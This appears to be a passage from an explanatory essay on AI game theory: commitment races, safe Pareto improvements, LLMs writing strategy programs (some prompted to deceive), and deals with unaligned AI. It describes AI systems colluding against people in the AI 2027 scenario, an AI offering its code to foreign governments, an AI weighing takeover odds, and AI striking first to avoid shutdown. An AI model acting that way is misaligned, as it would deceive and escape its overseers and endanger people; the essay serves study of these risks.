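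In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems separately decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later they end up in all-out war. Humans seldom go that far, partly because a person can't commit to lifelong revenge at will, whereas an AI system might be able to do so just by changing its code. An AI system might also care less about its reputation, or be harder to retaliate against.

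Kokotajlo didn't think disaster was the default outcome, and he described his claims as weakly held. One objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to recognize the trap. He replied that the race rewards systems for committing early, when they know less than they will later. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution in April 2025, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days. The proposal might still stop a small overlap, like the 4 units above, from turning into a disaster.

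### Safe Pareto improvements

Two sides that can't agree on who should win may still agree to make losing less destructive. In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer called this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to the game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original. Oesterheld had proposed an early form of the idea in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

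*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives an example in which an outsider can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better option for them depends on how they would have played. If each expects to win at Chicken, both may turn down a fixed payment that would leave them better off than a crash.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the payoffs without changing the players' incentives. Before the game, both players agree to choose tokens instead of actions, and to carry out an agreed action for each combination of tokens.

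| Choices | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Every choice that was better before is still better, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve. If each dares one time in six, which is an equilibrium of both games, their average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

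When both players choose the "dare" token, a lottery makes them actually crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. They can't agree that a collision will do no harm, because both would then dare. To produce the other new payoffs, one player makes a concession that nobody would normally make, and the winner pays some compensation.

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm done when threats are carried out. Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid starts to treat the deletion of a worthless file as exactly as bad as a blackout. A blackmailer could then threaten the file and expect the same concessions. If the system refused and the blackmailer carried out the threat, nobody would lose electricity.

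Other versions need less preparation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the programs first work out what they would otherwise have done. If the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines commitments that others can check only afterwards. Such checks may be easier to arrange than inspecting a rival's code beforehand.

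Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between players made improvements substantially more common and larger. It also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, which recreated part of the original dispute. A side that knows a conflict will be mild may also bargain more aggressively from the start, and a system that has already made an irreversible commitment can't take part.

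### Language models playing with open code

Language models can already write and read programs for games like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand an opponent's code. They collected 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

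The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the names of the strategies, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Much stronger models have come out since, but 88 percent accuracy would be a poor basis for a deal in which one mistake could be fatal.

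In a second experiment, copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. After each match, the copies could see the opponent's last program and write a new one. Each pairing had ten separate runs, each with ten rounds of rewriting. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive where that helped.

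The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents more often but didn't score much better than them. The honest copies lost only a moderate number of points to the other two groups. The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable. In a harder game about collecting coins, the copies that simply maximised their score took over.

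The models' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, as later programs relied more on the results of earlier moves. Repeated games allow cooperation without any code reading, since a player can punish a defection in the next round. The results are therefore weak evidence about a single, irreversible deal between two superpowers. The programs were also short scripts that anyone could inspect, unlike the opaque models that wrote them.

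AI agents have also cooperated without anyone setting up a game. Duclaux and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents shared a developer and a goal, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be between American and Chinese systems.

### When the systems bargain for themselves

An AI system could take part in a negotiation without having any interests of its own. As an adviser, it could predict which terms a rival would accept and draft a treaty for people to sign. Rendall and colleagues expect that future AI could also help monitor arms control. An AI inspector could read a country's confidential computing records, report only whether the country had broken the rules, and then be deleted. Each side could bring its own inspector and compare the results, which would make it harder to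 use an inspector with a hidden loyalty without being caught.

An AI system with its own goals is a party to the negotiation, even if its government thinks of it as an adviser. In one of the two endings of the *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese governments let their most advanced AI systems negotiate a peace deal, but neither system is loyal to its government. The systems design a joint successor, and both countries install it on tamper-evident chips because they expect it to keep the peace. The successor instead serves a compromise between the two systems' goals and eventually wipes out humanity.

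The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that this will happen. But the methods that let AI systems keep deals on people's behalf would also let them collude against people. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency generally led to more cooperation between programs, regardless of its purpose. Governments could reduce the danger by having unrelated systems review a proposed treaty, restricting direct contact between the negotiating systems, and rejecting any clause that people can't understand.

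An AI system could also bargain with an external actor. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that a system might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A state could then obtain a frontier system without building or stealing one. The deal would be worth little to that state if the system became strong enough not to need a partner.

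### Deals between people and AI systems

People could also bargain with an AI system whose goals differ from theirs. They would give the system something it wanted, such as computing power or a small share of future wealth, if it revealed its goals or helped with safety work. Lukas Finnveden examined such deals in his 2025 notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs.

Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has a 10 percent chance of success. An attempt is then worth 10 to it. If people can offer something that the system values at 20, at little loss to themselves, both sides do better with a deal. If the system's chance of success rises to 50 percent, an attempt is worth 50, and the system would reject the same offer. As in the bargain over 100 units, a deal should be made before one side becomes far stronger.

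A deal might also reduce the risk of a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which people fear that an AI system will seize power, and the system expects people to shut it down. Each side then has a reason to act first, even if both would rather cooperate.

The AI system would have to believe the company's offer. Developers routinely test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect a trick. The model also can't take the company to court, and the company might retire it before the payment is due. A company could make its offers more believable by never lying about them, or by giving the payment to an independent trustee in advance.

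People would also doubt the system's honesty, since it might confess to one hidden goal and conceal another, or invent a goal to collect the reward. The developer could give the reward in stages as it checked the system's claims, but some checks might take years. The deal would also cover only the copies the developer controls, and someone who stole the weights could make the system a better offer.
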